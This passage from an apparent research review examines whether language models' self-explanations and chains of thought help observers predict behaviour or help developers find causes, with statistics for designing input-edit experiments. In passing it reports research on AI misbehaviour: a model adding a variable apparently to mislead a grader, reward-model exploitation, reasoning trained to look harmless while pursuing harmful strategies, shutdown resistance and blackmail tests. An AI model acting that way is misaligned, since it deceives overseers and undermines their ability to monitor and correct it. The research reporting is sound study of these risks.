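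None of the tools improved the observers' predictions. The score is the chance that an observer rates an edit that matters above one that doesn't, so guessing would score 0.5. For Gemma-3-27B, Opus scored 0.814 from the transcript alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with a tool. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 0.793 to 0.654 with the text descriptions.

One reason is that the descriptions usually covered both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never linked them. Opus found an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. Otherwise it had to guess, and it sometimes guessed badly. In one case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The descriptions of Gemma's activations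 mentioned many famous streamers, and xqc is one, so Opus decided that changing the default would have no effect, but the change eliminated the behaviour. In a run without the tool, Opus had leaned towards the right answer.

The same kinds of tools have helped auditors find odd habits that researchers had deliberately trained into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that those habits stand out because they activate concepts that appear nowhere in the prompt, whereas the natural causes here were ordinary parts of the prompt. The researchers allowed only reading a model's activations, so the result doesn't apply to tools that change them. It also doesn't show whether tools that read activations help when no prompt edit could settle the question.

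### Why the two results differ

The models themselves don't explain the disagreement. Qwen3-8B was in both experiments, and its explanations gave a gain of 29% for Mayne and colleagues but none for Karvonen and colleagues, although the latter had switched off its reasoning. The experiments differed more in what they asked an observer to predict and how much the observer already knew:

| | Mayne and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues |
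|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | A choice between two answers about a record or dilemma | Something unexpected in an open-ended response |
| Change to the input | Mostly one or two listed features | An edit chosen to test a possible cause |
| What the observer predicts | The new answer | Whether the behaviour rate changes much |
| What the observer sees without the explanation | The first question, its answer and the new question | The full transcript, the behaviour rate and the edit |

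Karvonen and colleagues think the tasks are the most likely reason, and this seems right. An employee's record contains about a dozen features, and the prompt asked the model to list the most important ones. An explanation that names short tenure helps predict the model's answer for the next employee if that employee has been there longer. A prompt from a real conversation has far more features, and a model's explanation of why it misdescribed a function may never mention the parameter names.

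CHIVE also selects unexpected behaviour. If models explain themselves partly by repeating the reasons people usually give, as Haiku apparently did with its sum, their explanations should be worst when the real cause is unusual. Mayne and colleagues took their questions from existing tables without looking for surprising answers, so the usual reasons may have been right more often.

How much an explanation helps also depends on what the observer already knows. Karvonen and colleagues' observers read everything the model had written, which may already have contained most of the useful clues. Mayne and colleagues' predictors began with less and systematically overpredicted change. Without explanations, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of the cases where a model kept its answer. Explanations reduced this to between 12% and 20%. Some of the gain may therefore have come from explanations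 making the original answer seem well founded, which even an inaccurate explanation could do.

However, the observers' strength can't account for the whole difference. The untrained explanations didn't help even Karvonen and colleagues' weakest observer, which should have benefited most.

The kind of rationale also matters, but no kind is best everywhere. On questions about Wikipedia passages, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* reports that a chain of thought raised an observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 percentage points, while an after-the-fact explanation raised it by only 3 to 4. With the Qwen 3 models, however, Mayne and colleagues found that explanations to the user helped more than chains of thought. They suggest that the useful information was harder to find in the chains, which were more than five times as long. Much of the benefit on the Wikipedia questions came from information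 about the passage rather than the particular model, since Llama's reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points and of other models' answers by 18.2 on average.

### Whether models know more about themselves than observers do

A model's explanation may contain knowledge that another model couldn't have supplied, which researchers call privileged access. Mayne and colleagues tested for it by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer.

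GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that one employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation focused on her having been there for less than two years, while Sonnet's focused on her pay and position being low for her age and education. When the researchers changed her record to show a longer tenure and a postgraduate degree, GPT-5.2 predicted that she would stay, but Sonnet still predicted that she would leave. All five predictors correctly guessed a model's new prediction when they had read that model's own explanation, and guessed wrong when they had read the other model's.

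On average, a model's own explanations produced a normalized gain of 30% to 36%, only 1.7 to 4.3 points more than explanations by other models. This advantage was statistically significant in all five model families, but explanations from models that had played no part in the decision still provided about nine-tenths of the benefit.

Even this small advantage may not require a model to observe its own reasoning. If GPT-5.2 has learned to treat short tenure as a warning sign, that association can shape both its prediction and what it writes about tenure. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts earlier results showing that models are better at modelling themselves than other models. It similarly attributes this to the concepts a model has learned, and doesn't treat it as evidence that models are aware of how they process information.

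Earlier results are mixed. Binder and colleagues found that models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict that same behaviour. Song and colleagues replied that a model is generally good at predicting models similar to it, and is most similar to itself. The same reply applies to Mayne and colleagues' comparison, because they took the replacement explanations only from other model families. Taking explanations from a closely related model would be a stricter test. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) describes an even stricter standard from Song and colleagues, which requires a model to be more reliable about itself than any outside method that needs no more computation.

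The best evidence for self-knowledge comes from giving a model preferences nobody could guess. *Can LLMs Introspect?* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models to weigh features by randomly chosen amounts when making decisions. The models could later report these amounts, while models without the training could not. But the trained models may have recalled a fact about themselves that they learned in training, rather than observed how they made each decision.

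Karvonen and colleagues also looked for privileged access. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data to predict how edits would affect Qwen's behaviour, then did the same for Llama's. Neither model predicted itself better than the other did. Belinda Li and colleagues had found a self-explanation advantage with the same two models when the task was to judge whether a hint had affected an answer. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) notes that Li and colleagues also found that models need less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain other models. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be fragile, or may need more data to appear when the behaviour is more varied. A survey, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), calls the evidence on privileged access mixed.

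The results are worse when a model has to say in advance how it will behave. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, used nine behavioural tests with six smaller models and three large ones. In one, they measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, separately for each school or university subject. The model then predicted these rates, and the researchers calculated the correlation between predicted and actual rates, where 1 is a perfect match in ordering and spacing and 0 is no relation:

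| Basis for the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about "capable AI agents in general", after seeing the questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, after seeing the questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

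A model's predictions about itself were no better than its predictions about AI systems in general, even for large models. Asking about the model itself mainly made the answers more flattering. Models estimated rates of harmful behaviour 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a typical AI agent.

This is consistent with the findings of Mayne and colleagues, whose models were explaining particular decisions. An explanation written alongside a decision can reveal which features the model gave weight to, even if the model can't predict its behaviour across many situations. A model's stated reason for refusing one return should therefore be more useful to a developer than its estimate of how often it refuses returns.

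### Human readers

All the observers so far were language models. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without an explanation and then with one. The follow-ups changed the original question, for example by replacing a key word, changing "all" to "some" or adding a fact.

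The participants' accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a normalized gain of about 5%. With 700 predictions in each condition, a difference this small could easily be chance. But their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. A developer who reads an explanation may likewise feel much surer of what the model will do without predicting it noticeably better.

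Language models gained far more in the same study, about 31 percentage points for a weaker observer and 15 for a stronger one. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the models could apparently decline to guess, so some of their improvement may come from guessing more often. On questions that people also answered, the models' predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time. A test with language models as observers therefore doesn't show how much an explanation will help a person.

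The participants also wrote down how they made their predictions. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up. One participant read that only eligible students receive free or cheaper school lunches, and worked out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Others had less success when the follow-up changed a condition that the explanation didn't discuss. Explanations could also turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. One participant read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, and concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, but GPT-4 did not.

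## Why an unfaithful rationale can still help find a cause

An explanation that is a poor guide to what a model will do next can still be useful to a developer. An observer who predicts behaviour from an explanation has to rely on it, whereas a developer who can run experiments only needs ideas to test and can discard the ones that fail. The argument for reading an unfaithful rationale has three premises:

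1. A debugging aid is worth using if it shortens the search for the true cause.
2. A rationale shortens the search if the causes it names include the true one more often than the causes the developer would otherwise test first.
3. A false candidate costs only one test, provided that the developer runs the test before acting on the candidate.

None of these requires the rationale to be faithful. A rationale is useful in a search if it mentions one important cause, even if it also mentions several wrong ones and misdescribes how the right one worked. In the blackmail tests, for example, the sentences about survival had almost no effect themselves, but they pointed to the threat of replacement, which did have an effect.

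A rationale may identify the cause of a behaviour more often than a random guess would, because the same learned associations can shape both the behaviour and the explanation. But a model may also just repeat the reasons people usually give, so someone has to measure how often its stated reasons are right.

### Discovering a claim and justifying it

The argument relies on an old distinction in the philosophy of science between how somebody comes up with a hypothesis, called the "context of discovery", and the evidence for it, called the "context of justification". Richardson's *Freedom in a Scientific Society* traces the standard wording to Hans Reichenbach's 1938 book *Experience and Prediction*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Discovery*, defenders of the distinction saw a new idea as a leap of insight that no rules can govern, and justification as the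 systematic use of criteria. On this view, an unfaithful rationale is as legitimate a source of hypotheses as a hunch, because the evidence comes from the experiment.

Aufrecht (2010), in *Values in Science*, describes Reichenbach's contrast slightly differently, as one between how theories actually develop and their rational reconstructions. A model's rationale may be closer to a reconstruction, even though it reads like a record of how the model reached its answer. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had worked out a sum, it described the method children learn at school.

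Some philosophers reject the sharp separation between the contexts of discovery and justification. Arabatzis, in *On the inextricability of the context of discovery*, argues that the two are inseparable. In debugging, too, the source of a hypothesis matters somewhat before any test, because some sources are right more often than others. The source affects which hypothesis to test first, but even a hypothesis from a good source needs to be tested.

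### How many tests a rationale saves

Suppose the shop's developer has listed 20 possible causes of the wrong refusals. Exactly one is right, all are equally likely, and each test gives a clear answer. If the developer tests them in random order, finding the right one takes 10.5 tests on average.

Now suppose a rationale names three of the 20, and that rationales of this kind include the true cause 40% of the time. The developer tests those three first. If the true cause is among them, finding it takes 2 tests on average. Otherwise the developer has used up 3 tests and needs another 9 on average for the remaining 17 causes, making 12. The overall average is

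0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 12 = 8.0

The rationale saves 2.5 tests, even though it usually leaves out the true cause. More generally, if a rationale names k of N possible causes and includes the true one with probability p,

tests saved = (pN − k) / 2

The saving is zero when p = k/N. Here that is 15%, the chance that three causes picked at random would include the true one.

| How often the three named causes include the true one | Average number of tests |
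|---|---|
| 0% | 12.0 |
| 15% | 10.5 |
| 40% | 8.0 |
| 60% | 6.0 |
| 90% | 3.0 |

Even a rationale that never names the true cause adds only 1.5 tests, as long as the developer then tests the other causes. Skipping the tests and repairing the first cause named is much worse. Even if the rationale includes the true cause 40% of the time, that repair would be right only about 13% of the time, assuming the true cause, when included, is equally likely to be any of the three named.

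The value of this saving depends on how much each test costs. In Karvonen and colleagues' investigations, each experiment cost roughly 6 to 10 cents in fees for the investigator model, not counting the cost of running the model under study. At that price, the developer could test all 20 causes for about two dollars and would hardly need the rationale. The rationale would be more useful if each test required replaying a long agent run or retraining a model.

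The calculation also assumes that the true cause is on the developer's list. If it isn't, testing the listed causes won't find it, but a rationale that mentions it could lead the developer to add it. For instance, a developer could easily have missed the idea that a shutdown notice was part of a puzzle if Gemini hadn't written it down.

### What a mention and a silence are worth

How much the model's mention of a factor should change the developer's mind depends on how often the model names factors that mattered and how often it names ones that didn't. Karvonen and colleagues measured both rates by asking the model to explain its answers to MMLU questions that contained a cue, such as a professor's opinion or an answer in the metadata. The model's answer agreed with the cue in all 300 cases. By the same thresholds as for prompt edits, the cue had mattered in half of them and not in the rest.

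Qwen3.5-397B, before any training in explaining itself, credited the cue in 38% of the cases where it had mattered and 3% of those where it hadn't. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives

P(cue mattered | mention) = 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.03) ≈ 93%

P(cue mattered | silence) = 0.62 / (0.62 + 0.97) ≈ 39%

A mention is therefore strong evidence that the cue mattered, even though models in the hint experiments often left out a hint that had changed their answer. Because of those omissions, silence is only weak evidence that a cue didn't matter. The 93% is fairly uncertain because 3% of 150 is only four or five cases. If the true rate were 7%, the 93% would fall to 84%.

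Even odds are right for this experiment, where the cue mattered in half the cases. In a search among 20 causes, each starts with a 5% probability. With the same two rates, a mention would raise a cause's probability to 40%, and no mention would lower it to about 3%. The developer should test the mentioned cause first, but that cause would still be more likely wrong than right.

The rates vary a lot with who gives the explanation and what it is about:

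| Explainer | Credits the cue when it mattered | Credits it when it didn't | Probability after a mention | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B, untrained | 38% | 3% | 93% | 39% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, trained on CHIVE's reports | 70% | 29% | 71% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on CHIVE's reports | 59% | 58% | 50% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining Qwen3.5-397B's answers | 91% | 36% | 72% | 12% |
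| Claude Opus 4.8, explaining its verdicts on personal disputes | 100% | 100% | 50% | – |

Training made the larger Qwen model cite the cue as a reason more often, whether or not the cue had mattered. A mention therefore became weaker evidence that the cue had mattered, and the lack of one became stronger evidence that it hadn't. In the last row, a user showed Qwen a post about a personal dispute and said whether they thought the poster was in the wrong. Opus always attributed Qwen's verdict to the user's opinion. This was correct in every case where the opinion had mattered, but Opus's explanations couldn't be used to tell those cases from the others.

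The 3% probably doesn't apply to more conventional reasons. A model's rationale is unlikely to mention an answer key in the metadata unless the key affected the answer, but it may well mention the spring sale either way. If the assistant mentioned the sale in 60% of the refusals that depended on it and 50% of those that didn't, a mention would raise a 50% probability that the refusal depended on the sale to only about 55%. So if a rationale gives both an odd reason and a conventional one, it may be better to test the odd one first.

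### Guessing the cause from the behaviour alone

A developer can do better than picking causes at random, for example by describing the behaviour to another language model and asking it to guess the cause. Karvonen and colleagues tested such guesses on four causes published in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). Researchers had found these causes with natural language autoencoders, which turn a model's activations into text.

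Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without stating its cause. They gave each description to Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.5, whose training data predates the publication, and asked each model ten times for its top five hypotheses.

| Behaviour | Published cause | In Opus 4.1's first three guesses | In Opus 4.5's first three guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers an English prompt in Russian | Training examples with translated prompts but untranslated responses | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
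| Gives the right answer to a sum and ignores a tool's wrong one | The model had worked out the answer while reading the question | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Completes a rhyming couplet | The model had planned the rhyme by the end of the first line | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Keeps stating a wrong answer that its own reasoning contradicts | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

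The published cause was among the first three guesses in 74 of the 80 lists, and it came first in 57. These guesses are a much stronger baseline for judging a rationale than random picks. If three such guesses included the true cause only 60% of the time, the lowest rate in the table, the search among 20 causes would take 6.0 tests on average. A rationale that included it 40% of the time would then be a worse starting point than the guesses.

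However, four cases is a small sample, and the people who wrote the descriptions knew the answers, which may have influenced what they included. Published causes may also be unusually easy to guess, because researchers tend to write up the ones that make sense in hindsight.

Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always guess roughly the right cause within 10 to 100 attempts. But testing 100 guesses is a lot of work, so choosing which to test may be harder than generating them. A rationale could help with that choice even if it contains no new ideas, but the evidence is mixed. The untrained models' after-the-fact explanations didn't help observers judge which edits would matter. Chains of thought may be more useful. When a model's reasoning was visible, Opus 4.8 ranked an edit that mattered above one that didn't 87% of the time, compared with 81% for models that answered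 without reasoning. The two tests covered different behaviours, so the visible reasoning may not explain the difference.

### What reading can still add

The Russian case shows how reading descriptions of a model's activations can help a developer choose between guesses about the cause of a fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one of these conversations, the descriptions repeatedly included the idea that the user's first language was Russian, even before the prompt mentioned vodka. Claude still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". Conversations that switched to Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish showed the same pattern.

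Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore suspected training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They looked for these and found them. Opus 4.1 could have guessed this from the behaviour, but its early and persistent references to Russian gave the researchers a reason to check the training data. Training a version of the model without those examples would be a stronger test.

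Reading is also useful before anyone knows which behaviour to investigate, since a developer can't ask for guesses about a behaviour nobody has noticed. Karvonen and colleagues accept that tools for generating hypotheses are valuable for scanning many transcripts.

In one training transcript, Claude Mythos Preview had instructions not to use macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used" set to true. Descriptions of its activations suggested that the variable was there to mislead a grader. Claude never wrote about misleading a grader, so a search of its written reasoning would have missed this possible motive.

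An auditing experiment shows that the benefit depends on what other evidence is available. Researchers had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit errors in its reward model, the system that scores answers during training. For example, it put chocolate in recipes because it had learned that reward models prefer this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had AI agents look for the root cause of such habits. With the autoencoder, agents could find it without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably achieved. But the autoencoder brought no benefit when the agents could search the documents from the model's first stage of training, because those documents described the errors and a search for "reward model" turned up the explanation almost at once.

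The descriptions can contain invented details, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues check the hypotheses they draw from them by other methods. They also give more weight to claims that recur at several points in the text, because these are more often true. In the tool case, a rigged calculator returned 492 when the right answer was 491, and Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer before it called the tool. Attribution graphs supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were already active when Claude read the question, and they later outweighed the tool's 92.

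Such checks are necessary because an autoencoder can score well in training while producing nonsense. The forum post *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an autoencoder, built for the small model Qwen2.5-7B, that started from implausible statements. After training, it reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as ordinary autoencoders did, but 99.3% of its statements were still implausible.

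### When nobody runs the test

A false candidate does little harm only if somebody tests it, and many researchers seem to rely on chains of thought directly. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought, up to June 2025, and had GPT-4o classify them. They mainly asked it which of a paper's claims would become false if someone proved that chains of thought don't reflect the model's computation. In 21.7% of the papers, this would undermine a safety argument or a central method, such as diagnosing a model's errors by reading its chain of thought. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37).

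The overall figure may be too high. When a person classified 100 of the papers, they disagreed with GPT-4o about 10 that it had put in this group. At GPT-4o's overall rate, a sample of 100 would contain about 22 such papers, so nearly half of the papers it put in the group could be mistakes. Barez and colleagues checked the high-stakes fields more carefully, but in small samples. The survey also measures how many papers rely on chains of thought, which isn't quite the same as how many fail to test them.

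A stated reason can mislead a developer who doesn't test it. Arcuschin and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, is south of the Ajay River in India. It is, but the answer was no in 126 of 200 samples. One chain of thought included the argument that "south of" is meaningless for places on different continents. A developer who believed this might add a definition of "south of" to the prompt.

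But when the researchers swapped the two places, Gemini compared the hemispheres without difficulty and correctly answered no in 198 of 200 samples. It seems to have been biased towards "no" in either order, and one extra question was enough to cast doubt on its stated reason. Systematic contradictions like this appeared in 0.04% to 13% of question pairs, depending on the model. These rates cover only one kind of unfaithfulness, and the models are now old.

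People also find it hard to see which parts of a chain of thought mattered. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, studied chains in which DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solved simple maths problems. They removed one sentence at a time, had the model rewrite a later sentence, and counted the removed sentence as having mattered if the later one changed its meaning. They then asked 80 people with university degrees 50 questions about which of four sentences had mattered for a later one. As a hint, each question showed how the later sentence would have begun if the correct choice had been removed.

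Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and nobody scored above 48%. Even when at least half of them agreed on an answer, it was right only about 40% of the time. By the formula for tests saved, trying a participant's choice first would save 0.08 of the 2.5 tests needed on average to find the right sentence by testing four in random order. It would save about a quarter of a test with DeepSeek-R1's chains, where accuracy was 38%, but would take slightly more tests than a random order with Qwen's, where accuracy was 21%.

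This experiment probably makes people look worse at debugging than they are. In one example, the model writes that each sprint is 60 metres. The sentence that mattered was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step". Removing an earlier sentence that gives the distance had no effect, presumably because the question gives it too. Someone who chose the sentence with the distance had still understood the argument. The participants were also explaining individual sentences in correct solutions, whereas a developer is trying to explain a fault. But the result is a reason not to treat agreement between several readers as a substitute for a test.

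### Whether faithfulness is too strict a standard

People also give plausible but inaccurate reasons for what they do, as the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977. One could therefore object that it is too strict to require a model's reasons to match its computation, when nobody normally requires this of people. Barez and colleagues discuss the objection and reject it for three reasons:

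- In critical fields, others can check a person's account against evidence such as official documents, but people often use chains of thought without any such check.
- Training can lead a model to keep its aims out of its written reasoning, whereas people don't normally receive training of this kind.
- Researchers may inspect a model's activations in ways that would be illegal or immoral with a person's thoughts, so it is feasible to aim for text that matches the computation.

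A developer has good reason not to trust an unchecked rationale, but can still use it in debugging, where their experiments test what it suggests.

Training is a more serious problem, because it could make a rationale less likely than a random guess to include the true cause. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment by Baker and colleagues in which the reward during training depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while carrying out harmful strategies. After such training, the true cause may be what the text leaves out. In the search among 20 causes, this would add at most 1.5 tests if the developer also tested causes the text didn't mention, but a developer who saw nothing suspicious and stopped looking would never find the fault.

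Inspecting activations is a limited alternative, since Barez and colleagues themselves say that current tools often don't scale to the largest models. Arcuschin and colleagues also mention an argument from the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* that other methods of explaining models have similar problems with faithfulness and can express less. The false details in the autoencoders' descriptions are an example of these faithfulness problems.

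In practice, the two sides are closer than the objection suggests. Barez and colleagues regard a chain of thought as actively misleading when it rationalises an answer that came from a bias in the prompt. But they consider it partially useful when it silently corrects an error, and useful with validation when it omits a shortcut. They count Haiku's sum as an omitted shortcut and call such text "lossy, not false". That seems generous, because Haiku's explanation included carrying the one, a step that didn't appear in the graph of its computation.

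They also discuss a model that makes a correct diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation can help a doctor check the diagnosis, and it hardly matters for that purpose whether it is faithful. A developer who needs to know whether the model will be right about the next patient can't use it in the same way. But the developer can hypothesize that the diagnosis depends on the symptoms cited in the explanation, and test this by changing one of them in the patient's record.

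## What turns a hypothesis into a verified cause

If changing one symptom in the patient's record changes the model's diagnosis, that symptom may have influenced it. But a single changed answer may be due to chance, the edit may have altered something else, and the next patient's diagnosis may depend on other symptoms. The kind of evidence and how carefully a developer collected it determine what they can conclude.

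### What each kind of evidence supports

Roughly from weakest to strongest, the evidence in the cases so far supports these conclusions:

- A mention in one rationale gives the developer a candidate to test.
- A pattern across many rationales shows that the model often gives a certain reason. This tells the developer more if the reason is rarer when the behaviour is absent, though something else could still produce both.
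- A controlled edit to the input can show that a feature of the prompt affects the behaviour rate.
- Editing or resampling the rationale can show whether the written text affects what comes after it.
- An intervention on the model's activations can show that a particular internal state affects the output.
- A repair that works on fresh cases, while repairs based on rival explanations fail, shows that the cause is general enough to act on.

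The order isn't strict. An activation experiment takes more work than an input edit but may not show a developer which line of the prompt to change.

| Case | Strongest evidence | What it supports | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA's arithmetic | Repair: adding a calculator | Calculation errors caused some wrong answers | Repairs for the other types of error |
| Failed agent runs | Replays with an edited plan or instruction | Some edits can rescue a run | Unedited replays from the same point |
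| Planted hints | Input edit: adding the hint | Hints change answers, often without a mention | Repeated samples in the twelve-model test |
| Haiku's sum | Activation experiments | The explanation leaves out two routes to the answer | Whether other routes contributed |
| Shutdown resistance | Input edits: clearer priorities, later shutdown | Unclear instructions can explain Gemini's resistance | A separate test of each change in wording |
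| Blackmail | Resampling the rationale | Sentences about survival had no detectable effect | A test for an unwritten motive |
| Attack on a real software project | Input edit: saying that the maintainer is real | The information doesn't stop an attack under way | The same test before the attack begins |
| `randomNum` error | Input edits, including tests of rivals | Parameter names caused the error in one script | Other scripts, and a repair |

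Only two repairs, the calculator and the software packages added to InterCode, were tried on a whole set of tasks, and neither was compared with alternative repairs. Most of the other conclusions rest on edits to a prompt or a rationale, so they depend heavily on the quality of those edits.

### Designing an input edit

CHIVE, the system that found the `randomNum` error, follows most of the steps of a sound experiment:

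1. Fix the behaviour and the measure in advance, as CHIVE does with its yes/no question. A developer who could reword the question after seeing the results might choose the wording that gives the biggest effect.
2. Change one factor. A judge model that doesn't know the result compares the two prompts and flags any edit that changes several things. About 90% of the claims Karvonen and colleagues checked passed.
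3. Take equally many samples from both prompts, with the same settings.
4. Make a control edit of the same kind that shouldn't remove the behaviour. Renaming the parameters to `upper` and `lower` changes as much text as renaming them to `a` and `b`, but keeps the suggestion of a range. The error rate stayed at 57%, so renaming alone doesn't explain the fall to 3%.
5. Test a rival explanation. The error might have come from the surrounding animation code, but it was just as common when Gemma saw the function alone.
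6. Rerun the edit. CHIVE gives another agent a short description of the edit, such as changing an athlete to a musician, and the agent writes its own version. About 90% of claims held up, which suggests that most of the effects didn't depend on exact wording.

Under CHIVE's thresholds, an edit has an effect if it changes how often a behaviour occurs by at least 50 percentage points, and no effect if the change is at most 15. These thresholds suit common faults better than rare ones. CHIVE investigates behaviours that occur at least 30% of the time, but an edit that eliminates a 30% behaviour lowers the rate by only 30 points, so it doesn't count as an effect.

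Another weakness is that CHIVE uses the same 30 responses to notice a behaviour and to measure its original rate. When a system screens thousands of prompts, some behaviours will stand out because they happened to be unusually common in the sampled responses. Their rates would tend to fall in a new sample, even without an edit. Sampling the original prompt again would solve this with little extra compute.

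### How many samples to take

If a behaviour has a true rate of p under both prompts, and the developer takes n samples from each, the standard error of the difference is

SE = √(2p(1 − p) / n)

It is largest when p is one half:

| Samples from each prompt | Standard error | A 30-point difference, in standard errors | A 50-point difference, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 points | 1.3 | 2.2 |
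| 30 | 13 points | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 7 points | 4.2 | 7.1 |

Chance alone produces a difference of two standard errors or more about 5% of the time. A 30-point difference is therefore fairly good evidence with 30 samples from each prompt, but weak evidence with 10.

Small differences are harder to interpret. If the rate falls by 10 points with 30 samples from each prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 35 points to a rise of about 15. CHIVE would count this as no effect, but the developer can conclude only that a very large effect is unlikely. To detect a true 15-point difference four times out of five, the developer would need about 175 samples from each prompt.

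When a behaviour never occurs in n samples, the highest rate that is still compatible with this at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Gemini accepted the shutdown in all 1,000 episodes once the instructions gave it priority, so its true non-compliance rate was probably below 0.3%. That still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million similar episodes. For o3 and o4-mini, with 500 samples each, the limit is 0.6%. After only 20 successful replays of the shop's refund, the limit would be about 14%. Each limit applies only to the prompt tested.

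### Trying many edits and reporting one

A developer who tries enough edits will eventually find one that seems to work. Suppose they try 15 edits, none of which has any real effect, and accept any result that chance would produce 5% of the time. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of at least one false discovery is

1 − 0.95¹⁵ ≈ 54%

Someone who reads only about the successful edit can't tell that it was the best of 15.

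With 30 samples per batch, CHIVE's 50-point rule protects well against chance differences. Even when the true rate is near one half, where chance differences are largest, two batches from the same prompt would differ by 50 points or more only about once in several thousand comparisons. With 10 samples, the number CHIVE uses to produce training data, this would happen about 4% of the time, and the chance of at least one false discovery in eight independent comparisons would be nearly 30%.

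The simplest safeguard is to rerun the best-performing edit with new samples of both prompts and report only the new result. Alternatively, the developer can require a larger difference for each edit. With 15 edits and 30 samples from each prompt, they would need a difference of about 38 percentage points to keep the overall risk of a false positive near 5%. In either case, they should list every edit they tried. CHIVE's reports are a good example because they include failed hypotheses with their measured rates.

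### When a real cause seems to have no effect

A well-designed edit can still miss a real cause when another is enough by itself, as when the spring sale and the miscounted days can each lead to a refusal. To check for this, the developer tests four prompts, two of which move both dates into March but keep them 29 days apart. The wrong refusal rates might be:

| | Sale in the record | No sale in the record |
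|---|---|---|
| Dates in March and April | 92% | 90% |
| Both dates in March | 88% | 4% |

Removing the sale and moving the dates together lowers the rate by 88 points. Removing only the sale lowers it by 2 points and moving only the dates lowers it by 4, so neither would seem to matter if tested separately. With ten suspected causes, there would be 45 pairs to test, and a rationale that mentions both the sale and the dates could help the developer choose a pair.

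A related problem with resampling a rationale is that a new sentence may do the same thing as the one it replaces. *Thought Anchors* (2025) reports that this usually happens with sentences that perform a calculation or express uncertainty, and less often with plans and recalled facts. A developer who resamples a calculation without reading the replacements may therefore be comparing two versions of the same step.

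### When the edit changes how the model works

An edited rationale may also be unlike anything the model would write. In the blackmail scenario, Macar and colleagues found that handwritten objections had no visible effect on the nearby reasoning 24.5% of the time, compared with 11.4% for objections the model itself had produced at that point.

In *Schrödinger’s CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) found that an edit can change the process it is supposed to measure. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B add pairs of three-digit numbers in steps, such as 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541. They changed one digit of a running total, for example turning the second 511 into 611, and checked whether the model then wrote 641. For this step, the model followed the edited number only 21.1% of the time, which suggests it hardly used the written total.

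The researchers then controlled the model's attention, which determines how much it draws on each earlier token. When they imposed attention patterns from unedited runs, the model followed the edited number 73.3% of the time. With patterns from other edited runs, it did so only 14.7% of the time, so fixing the attention alone didn't explain the increase. The edit had apparently led the model to rely less on the edited number. The step may therefore matter much more in an ordinary run than the text edit suggested. However, imposing attention patterns is also artificial and could make the model rely on a number it would normally ignore.

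Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane found the opposite bias, in which text edits made the steps look more important than activation experiments did. The difference may come from the tasks. GPT-OSS can add the original numbers again when a subtotal looks wrong, whereas a model following facts about invented names can't rely on knowledge from training. A developer should be especially careful about calling a step unimportant when the model could get the answer another way.

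### When the result doesn't isolate the cause or generalise

Investigators can easily miss that an edit changes more than one thing. In one `randomNum` test, the investigator added a comment explaining that `max` was a multiplier and `min` an offset. Gemma still gave the wrong range 73% of the time, but the comment also repeated both misleading names, so the result doesn't rule out that explanations help. A comment that described the first and second parameters without naming them would be a better test of whether they do.

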